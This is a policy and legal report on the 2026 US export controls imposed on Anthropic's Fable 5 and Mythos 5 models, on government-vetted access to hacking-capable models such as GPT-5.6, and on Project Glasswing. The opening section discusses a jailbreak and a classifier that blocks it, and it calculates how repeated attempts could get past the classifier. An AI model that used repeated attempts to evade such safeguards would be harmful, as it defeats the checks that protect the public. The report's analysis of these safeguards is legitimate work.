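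The main technical change was a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. That is a large improvement, but a determined user can try repeatedly. If 1 per cent of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate suspicious activity, which should make repeated attempts easier to spot.

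The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, her first prediction was too strong, but the company concedes the second. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the burden falls hardest on organisations that need help with security but will never qualify for Mythos. Attackers, meanwhile, can use foreign and open-weight models without these restrictions.

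Anthropic also announced several commitments to the government:

- Officials will get earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- Anthropic will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

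Anthropic describes these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so the list does not show which, if any, the government demanded in return for lifting the controls. Lutnick's June 26 letter mentions a commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but does not give its terms.

To avoid another argument about how serious a jailbreak is, Anthropic began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It considers how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. Officials could accept the system and still disagree about the second score, because it depends on how the technique performs on tasks that Amazon did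 not try.

### What customers lost

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. They had it for about three and a half days, then lost it for more than 18. Few businesses could have come to depend on it that quickly, and they still had Anthropic's older models. Security teams that had planned to use Mythos 5 lost more. Just Security notes that many allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had directed US agencies to ensure that no company could disable AI systems that their own national-security staff relied on.

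The greater damage was probably to customers' confidence. In a note quoted by Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote, "You can't rely on something that could be switched off." Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, thought the order gave buyers a reason to prefer open models, which the US government cannot shut off. The timing was also awkward for Anthropic, which had confidentially filed to go public a few weeks earlier. But Axios points out that developers often run new models at a loss at first, so the shutdown saved Anthropic some money.

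### Facts still in dispute

The two sides disagree about whether the government initially accepted Fable 5's release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its deployment. The source in Axios's reconstruction said only that Anthropic had given notice several times and officials had not objected. But an administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official may have meant the talks on June 12, after the launch, in which case all three accounts could be true.

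Chinese access may also have influenced the decision. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had reached Mythos. Semafor later reported that US officials thought some partners were too closely linked to China, apparently referring to a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the Fable 5 jailbreak, though officials could have had the suspicion without mentioning it. If the suspicion was an important reason, a better classifier on Fable 5 would not have addressed it, because the problem would have been which organisations had Mythos. Limiting the June 26 list to US institutions would have addressed it, so the limit is consistent with Semafor's report but does not confirm it.

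The government has not published the standard it applied. Ten days before the order, Trump had signed an executive order that made pre-release testing voluntary and avoided a licensing system. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked the Commerce Department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). On August 4, five Democratic senators were still pressing the administration on how it decides that a model is a national-security risk (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Without a published standard, other developers cannot tell whether a similar jailbreak would lead to a similar order.

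## Whether using a model from abroad is an export

The June order treated every foreign person's use of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 as an export that needed a licence, though most of those people received only the models' answers and no part of the models themselves. Congress has given the Commerce Department wide power over exports, but lawyers disagree about whether that power covers access to hosted models, and no court has ruled on the order.

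### From the statute to the letter

The Commerce Department's power over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which appears in the United States Code as *Export Control Reform* (2019). The Act covers "items", meaning goods, software and technology. Sending an item out of the country "in any manner" is an export, and so is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A foreign person is anyone except US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected groups such as refugees.

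The Bureau of Industry and Security writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. According to its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they apply to nearly everything of American origin, but an exporter needs a licence only if another rule requires one. The usual reason is that the item is on the Commerce Control List, or that the buyer, destination or use is a concern. Published software is outside the regulations, so this dispute does not affect open-weight models.

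The bureau can use an is-informed letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, with immediate effect and no public rulemaking. Commerce used such letters fairly regularly before June 2026. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes earlier letters that restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often as a first step towards public rules. Nvidia received one in 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. In those cases the company was shipping a physical product, which is plainly an export. A letter can only add a licence requirement to something that is already an export.

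Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two provisions in the letter of June 12. One was section 744.22 of the regulations, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for "specific" exports if the bureau sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military-intelligence services of China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or the countries under the tightest US embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea. The services listed include Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. Civilian spy agencies come under a different section.

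The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Act itself. It lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert cited by Reuters said Commerce had never used this power before.

Under the Act, several agencies must first identify the technology together, through a process that includes public comment. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed this process. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. That position is easier to defend for a letter under section 744.22 than for a control on emerging technology, because the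 Act ties emerging-technology controls to technology identified through the joint process. The government could reply that interim controls would be of little use if they had to wait for public comment.

### Four people and what reaches them

The table applies the existing definitions to four people, none of whom is a US citizen or permanent resident.

| Person | What the person receives | Is it an export? |
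|---|---|---|
| Engineer in Warsaw who downloads the weights | A copy of the weights | Yes |
| Indian employee in California who works on the weights | Direct access to the weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| User in Paris who sends a prompt | Text | Not of the model, but perhaps of the answer |
| Brazilian student in Boston who sends a prompt | Text | Not of the model, but perhaps of the answer |

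Sending the weights to the engineer in Warsaw is clearly an export, because they leave the United States, whether they count as technology or software. The regulations exempt unclassified files that stay encrypted from end to end, if the encryption meets certain standards and the owner does not deliberately store them in China or another arms-embargoed country. Anthropic could therefore keep an encrypted backup in Poland, but giving the engineer the means to decrypt it would need the same permission as sending the weights.

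The case of the employee in California is harder. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and the regulations expressly exclude object code, the compiled form of a program that computers run but people cannot easily read. Weights resemble object code in that computers can use them but people cannot read them. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights "the actual technology item itself", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also concludes that access to them is probably a release of technology. The AI Diffusion Rule supports this view, because it put weights in classification 4E091, where E stands for technology.

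The employee has therefore probably received a deemed export to India. There would be no deemed export if the employee became a permanent resident, or had permission to open the files but never did. Akin Gump's *Export Control Reform Offers Revisions to Key Terms* quotes the bureau's 2016 explanation that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it reveals nothing. Rozenshtein warns that restricting such employees could shut out some of the researchers a developer needs to fix the problems that worry the government.

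A user in Paris receives only the model's answer, while the weights stay on the server. If that server is in Europe, the weights left the United States when someone installed them on it, and the user's prompt does not export them again.

For years the bureau took the same view of cloud services. Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* summarises the bureau's 2009 advisory opinion, which held that providing computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the regulations as long as the provider does not export controlled software or technology. In a third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) considered software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it, which is close to how people use Claude. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that companies have relied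 widely on these opinions, and that all three were still on the bureau's website after the June order. But under the regulations, an advisory opinion is not a ruling on whether an item is subject to them, so the opinions are strong evidence of how the bureau interpreted the regulations in the past but do not guarantee that it will keep the same interpretation.

Some cloud services also send a small program, though not the model itself, to the customer's computer. The National Law Review points out that this program is subject to the regulations even if the rest of the service is not.

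The government's case is weakest for the student in Boston, because nothing needs to cross a border. The student's use could only be a deemed export, but the student sees neither the weights nor the source code. Even giving the student a compiled program would not count as one.

The Commerce Department evidently regarded hosted use of a model as an export. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of June 26, which waived the licence requirement for "deemed exports and reexports" of Mythos 5 to the approved partners' foreign employees. These employees used Mythos 5 as a hosted service, so they needed a waiver only if Commerce counted hosted use as an export.

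### How the government could defend the order

The government's best argument is that the model's answers can themselves be exports. The regulations control information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and a machine can supply such information as well as a person can. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers answers that would help with cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gives the user in Paris working instructions for building hacking software that is on the control list, the user can read the answer and it has crossed a border, so Commerce does not have to stretch the meaning of "release". The 2009 cloud opinion left room for this argument because, as the National Law Review notes, a provider can export technology as instructions or technical help without sending any software.

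But most answers contain no controlled technology. An explanation of French tenancy law doesn't, yet the order covered it because Lutnick restricted the models rather than dangerous answers. Mayer Brown adds that the letter did not identify any controlled items that the models would help someone make or use. The argument would better support requiring a licence for particular kinds of answer, or an order to block them, which Anthropic's classifiers were already meant to do.

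The government could reply that it did not trust the classifiers. If a jailbreak could produce dangerous answers at any time, the cautious course was to stop all foreign access until Anthropic fixed it. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban needs a justification like this. The justification depends on how well the safeguards worked, which is disputed. S&P Global quotes Kessler saying that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

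This argument has a legal difficulty, because the model has not yet produced the dangerous answers. Harvard Law Review compares them to the "potential access" that the bureau said in 2016 was not a release. Section 744.22 allows Commerce to act on a risk about where an export will end up, but it still requires an export.

Distillation offers another line of defence. Commerce might argue that a rival who can distil a model from its answers has in effect received the model. Harvard Law Review expects this argument and answers it with object code. A skilled person can work backwards from object code to source code, but the regulations still do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The argument also fits ordinary users badly. Epoch AI's estimate for distilling DeepSeek's R1 was about 4 billion tokens, so one answer of 1,000 tokens would supply

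1,000 ÷ 4,000,000,000 = one four-millionth

of the material. That might justify limits on bulk use, but it does not explain why the student in Boston needs a licence to ask one question.

A rule on software keys might also help the government. Since December 2024 the regulations have applied the same controls to software and to the keys that let customers use it. Commerce could argue that a Claude login is such a key. But the rule seems to be meant for customers who hold a copy of a program and need to unlock it, and the cloud opinions would have very little effect if every password counted as a key.

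### A rule about military spies applied to all foreigners

Even if a prompt is an export, section 744.22 is an odd basis for restricting every foreigner. It concerns the military-intelligence services of a short list of countries, but the order also applied to users such as a hospital in Toronto. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds. The hospital's application would also have faced the section's presumption of denial, a policy meant for suppliers of agencies such as the GRU.

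The government responds that access can be diverted, since Chinese users had already reached Claude through intermediaries in other countries. This is a reasonable argument for restricting anonymous foreign accounts. It is a weaker argument for restricting Anthropic's own foreign staff, because the company can identify them. Restricting foreign accounts also would not stop an intermediary from opening an account in the United States.

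Section 4817 is not limited to the same countries, so it may have been the better basis for a worldwide rule. But Commerce must consider which countries already face export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology when it sets the level of control under that section. Congress also warned in the Act that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective on items widely available from foreign sources. Anthropic later reported that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws that had prompted the order.

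Commerce might have had firmer authority for a narrower order. The Act lets the government control Americans' activities relating to foreign military intelligence services, whether or not they export anything. That could cover running a model for Chinese military intelligence, but it would not cover running one for the student in Boston.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce explicit power over remote use. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item over a network, from somewhere other than where the item is, if Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to US security or foreign policy.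 The bill restricts nothing by itself, so Commerce would still have to write the rules.

The bill's sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips, but their definition of remote access is broad enough to cover models. If Claude runs on a server in Virginia, a user in Paris has remote access to it. A student in Boston apparently does too, because under the definition the user has to be away from the server but doesn't have to be in another country.

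The bill complicates the government's defence of the June order. Its main sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that under current law export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". If Commerce could already control remote access, Congress would have had little reason to add that power. But another supporter, Gabe Amo, said more cautiously that the law did not "explicitly cover" remote access. The members were also talking mostly about chips, and what the House believed in 2026 does not settle what Congress meant in 2018.

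Commerce's later conduct also fits the view that it lacks general authority over remote use. Its rule on rented computing power, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a licence for the chips that go into overseas data centres instead of treating the rental as an export.

The Senate has a narrower bill, announced in December 2025 (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). According to PRIA's *Remote Access Security Act*, a legislation tracker's summary, the bill covers "infrastructure as a service", or rented computing, and only for items on the Commerce Control List. It would cover a Chinese company that rents H100s but probably not a person who uses Claude, since Anthropic sells the use of a finished model and model weights are no longer on the list. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*,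 a think tank's brief, recommends expanding the Senate definition.

According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the Senate had not yet voted on the bill at the end of July 2026. An earlier version had stalled there. The law firm gave the new version "a meaningful chance" of becoming law, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. Whether the new version would authorise another order like the one in June depends largely on which definition Congress adopts, the House's or the Senate's.

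### Emergency powers and the exemption for information

A president who could not use export law might turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for many US sanctions. It lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, so the government would not have to show that a prompt is an export. The Treasury already uses the Act to restrict some cloud services for Russia.

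But the Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials" from the emergency law, so that books, films and news can move freely across borders. A Harvard Law Review essay considers it arguable that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. The answers are information in the everyday sense, but the essay describes the exemption as covering material that already exists, and the model writes each answer only after a user asks. A court might therefore treat the service as more like consulting than selling books.

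The 2018 Act incorporates the emergency law's exemption twice, although Harvard Law Review treats it as a limit that export law lacks. Section 4813(b) forbids Commerce to use the Act against most items that the emergency law exempts. Section 4817(b)(4)(A) repeats the ban for emerging technology, and it applies directly to one of the two powers that Lutnick cited. The exemption has exceptions, including one for some material already under export control for security reasons, so its effect on a model with hacking abilities is uncertain.

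Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the export rules' separate exemption for widely distributed software. This seems doubtful, because Anthropic gave the public a service but kept the software. It could hardly claim that it had published the model while also claiming that its users never received it.

Emergency powers became harder to rely on in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs the administration had imposed under them. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, attributes the ruling largely to the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise government decisions of great economic or political importance. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, so it would need another way to act against a single company overnight.

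### The Legion lawsuit

On June 23, 2026, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, sued the US government in a federal court in Washington, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion employs developers in Canada and was building Fable 5 into products that draft and manage legal cases. In its court complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion alleged that Anthropic had acted only "under threat of enforcement consequences". Legion needed to establish this because it was suing the government over a service that Anthropic had switched off.

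Legion asked the court to cancel the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the export law and the emergency law, and it invoked the Berman Amendment and the major questions doctrine. The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency, so arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers was probably Legion's best option.

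Legion also argued that no export classification covered access to a hosted model. This was correct, since 4E091 covered only model weights, but it would not have been enough to win. Section 744.22 lets Commerce require a licence for any item subject to the regulations, even one not on the control list. Legion still had to persuade the court that no export had taken place, or that Commerce had misused Section 744.22.

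The court never ruled because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, which represented Legion. Anthropic, which had received the order and lost the most from it, negotiated instead of suing. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get results faster by negotiating. But if companies always negotiate, Commerce can keep using its interpretation without a court ever ruling on it.

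### What a court would still have to decide

Under the current text, Commerce would probably win a case about sending weights abroad and lose one about an ordinary prompt from a student in Boston. It is harder to predict how a court would rule on answers that contain real attack instructions, or how much weight it would give to officials' judgement of a security threat. Commerce has not given up the power it claimed. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee in July that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers ignored the voluntary review process.

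Mayer Brown sees two ways to read the June order. On the narrow reading, Commerce was concerned only with models that have offensive hacking abilities. On the broad reading, almost any foreigner's use of an American AI service could require a licence, as could foreign employees' work on AI systems. The broad reading would also affect companies that only buy AI. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig warns them to look for internal tools that automatically send requests to a restricted model. An American bank could make a deemed export each time a foreign programmer used such a tool, even if nobody chose to open Claude.

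Commerce could make its position clearer without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish technical thresholds under 0Y521, a temporary classification for items that are not yet on the control list. Developers would then know which models the government considers dangerous. But a classification controls only exports of the item it describes, so a court might still have to decide whether prompting a model from abroad counts as an export.

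## Access for selected customers, from Project Glasswing to government approval

If a developer agrees to serve only customers that officials accept, the US government can restrict access without having to prove that a prompt is an export. In April 2026 Anthropic largely chose for itself which organisations could use its strongest model. In late June OpenAI released a new model to about 20 companies at the Trump administration's request, and in July CNBC reported that officials would choose the first customers for future models as well. The White House denies that it approves releases.

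### Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic launched a programme to give selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says access was limited because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

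The eleven launch partners were all based in the United States. They were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered participants up to $100 million in free use. There was a good security reason to include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which maintain software that billions of people use. But they also sell Claude through their cloud services, and a developer that decides who gets its best model can favour its business partners.

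On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many worked in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic picked organisations whose code many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The announcement did not name the organisations or countries.

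US officials had some influence on these choices from the start. In April, Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were working with government agencies to decide who would get their hacking-capable models. By May, Washington was opposing wider access to Mythos Preview on security grounds, according to Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026).

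### The value of a head start

If defenders get a model like Mythos Preview first, they can repair software flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not among the chosen partners, found the risks credible and called the extra time for defenders "a reasonable trade-off".

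Organisations outside the programme also benefit when its members fix shared software. A Spanish bank that runs Linux can install fixes for the flaws Mythos Preview found in it, even if the bank has never used the model. But the bank probably also has its own programs, some of them decades old, that nobody in the programme will examine. Fixes can also endanger organisations that are slow to install them, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

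European banks were among the organisations most worried about Mythos. Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official, told Schaefer that the model could expose flaws quickly enough to cause failures across a closely connected financial sector that still relies on ageing software. Leading American banks already had access, but in mid-June no European bank did, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

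A practical argument for keeping the group small is that more searchers would add to a backlog. The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or about 200 each, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing them. The argument is weaker for a bank that would search its own code and make its own repairs. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will need such tools. About 200 organisations were in the programme in June, which would be one in a thousand if the number needing the tools is 200,000.

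### Why EU institutions had to wait

By May 11 the European Commission had been asking for access to Mythos Preview for weeks and had met Anthropic four or five times. Schaefer reports two possible explanations for the delay, neither from Anthropic. One is that Washington opposed wider access. The other, suggested by University of Cambridge researcher Harry Law, is that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers, with as little bureaucracy and risk of leaks as possible. Law called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity", whereas Britain's AI Security Institute had a proven record.

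If Law is right, the EU could earn access by building a respected testing body, but if Washington's opposition was the reason, the EU could do little except negotiate with the US government. Public evidence does not show which reason mattered more.

OpenAI, meanwhile, offered the AI Office and European governments and businesses its own model capable of hacking, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and briefings from its engineers. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's work with governments, told Schaefer that AI companies "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". The offer won OpenAI goodwill in Brussels and hurt a competitor's standing there. It also makes security less convincing as the only reason for the EU's exclusion. Britain's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 nearly as capable as Mythos Preview, yet Schaefer mentions no objection from Washington to OpenAI's offer.

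The Commission expected to gain legal leverage over Anthropic in August, when the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission would then "ensure" that it received access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. But at the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

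Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would keep its access secure. The US order of June 12 cut off foreign use of Mythos 5, the successor model. After that, Brussels had to negotiate with the White House as well as Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

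AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that ENISA had Mythos 5 by September 10 and was testing it. According to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), that was three months after selected partners received the model. It was also five months after the first American partners received Mythos Preview. Under Anthropic's June forecast, an organisation that joined on June 2 had 6 to 12 months before comparable models became common, while ENISA had about three to nine. ENISA's access doesn't by itself let a European bank examine its own code.

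### The executive order of June 2

On the day Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order on how the government should deal with models that are very good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review.

The review begins with a classified test of a model's hacking abilities. If those abilities exceed a threshold, the director of the National Security Agency designates the model a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else. After that, the developer and the government together select trusted partners for early access.

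If an American developer had a covered model ready on September 1, the government could examine it until October 1, when the trusted partners would receive it. The public would get it later, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners' head start may last. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days. *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials focused on national security and those opposed to regulation.

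The order does not mention foreign partners. Its stated aims for early access are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but it does not specify whose. A Dutch electricity company could therefore become a trusted partner if the developer and US officials chose it, but the order does not entitle it to be considered.

The section on the review also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. It does not prohibit the government from imposing such requirements under other laws, and another clause expressly preserves the government's powers under those laws. The Commerce Department could therefore require a licence for foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later without contradicting the order's text, even if this seemed to go against the order's purpose.

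Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The new review process was not yet ready when the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that the White House's cybersecurity and science offices wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before and wanted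 to be sure the relevant agencies had tested and approved it.

Axios's source said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The test results in OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) partly support that description. Sol, the strongest of the model's three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, however, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI judged it below the "critical" level in its own safety rules.

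OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the small group on June 26. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over who was included. OpenAI said publicly that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it sent officials a list. But Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies, and that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but nothing this strict. The memo is probably the better guide, since OpenAI had to be more diplomatic about the government in public, though it also had an interest in making clear to customers and staff that the delay wasn't its own idea.

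The Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on July 9, 13 days after the limited release. On July 7, OpenAI announced that it was expanding preview access "globally", according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. This suggests most of the first partners were American, though OpenAI did not name them in its launch announcement.

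Unlike the June 12 order, the limit on GPT-5.6 did not formally depend on nationality. American companies that were not on the list had to wait, just as foreign ones did. OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from defenders and "global partners who need them" and should not become the normal way to release models. It cooperated because it thought cooperating was the quickest way to a broad release.

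| Date in 2026 | Model | First users | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | 11 launch partners and over 40 others | Anthropic, in contact with US officials |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Anthropic, after working with the US government |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 | More than 100 US institutions | Commerce Department |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies | OpenAI, with government approval according to Altman |

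### CNBC's report and the White House's denial

On July 17, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models. One person said that in future releases to selected partners, the government would have to explicitly approve each one. That week, the White House had launched "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse for the government and companies to find and fix software flaws. An anonymous source said Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of who gets access to new models.

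A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that decisions about their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which reported that GPT-5.6 had received a green light, had earlier quoted a White House official, possibly the same one, as saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

The denial is legally accurate, since no licence requirement applied to GPT-5.6 and OpenAI could have refused the request. But refusing would have been risky, because the same government had forced Anthropic's two newest models off the market less than two weeks earlier. OpenAI could have made the formal decision itself and still done what officials wanted. The denial is much harder to reconcile with Altman's statement that officials were approving customers one by one.

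CNBC's claim about future releases has weaker support because it relies on anonymous sources describing plans. The June executive order called for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing flaws, but gave it no role in choosing customers. However, the order separately directed the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. An office that provides this help could easily end up deciding who gets access first.

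CNBC also reported that the government's plans put the future of company programmes such as Project Glasswing in doubt. Anthropic nevertheless expanded its own selection process on October 6 with a Cyber Verification Program that has three levels of access. Security teams apply for the level that suits their work, and existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access level. Anthropic's notice mentions no government approval of applicants. Companies therefore still appear to run at least part of the selection, though officials could be involved without a public announcement.

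The administration was also under pressure not to delay American models for long. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on the day of CNBC's report. David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic a month earlier, called the model's performance "concerning" and warned that the United States would lose the AI race if "we bog ourselves down".

### Trusted partners abroad

Four days after the June 12 order, Reuters reported that G7 leaders were discussing exemptions for a limited number of "trusted partners". Delegates had raised the idea mainly with Lutnick at the opening dinner of their summit in France. One diplomatic source said the partners could be countries or companies. According to an updated version of the story, published by Arab News as *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, wider access would help G7 countries better defend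 themselves against hacking by rivals such as China.

It is unclear who proposed privileged access for trusted partners. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, a think tank on relations between the United States and Europe, says that Lutnick "pitched" it. Reuters's sources say only that delegates discussed it with American representatives, so the idea may have come as much from allies as from the Americans. Neither account mentions any terms, and the diplomats expected no public statement.

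The first list of trusted partners, on June 26, contained only US institutions. The Commerce Department lifted its controls four days later, so Anthropic could resume the wider Glasswing expansion, but the department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls rather than face "something that gets imposed".

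Granados Hernández warns that a trusted-partner scheme would make access a privilege that Washington can grant or revoke at will, with allies competing for a place on the list. The scheme would still be better for allies than the June 12 order, which excluded all foreigners. How much better depends largely on whether governments and companies can find out how to qualify.

By September 9 the US government had still not published its framework for reviewing models. That day 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies could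 disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

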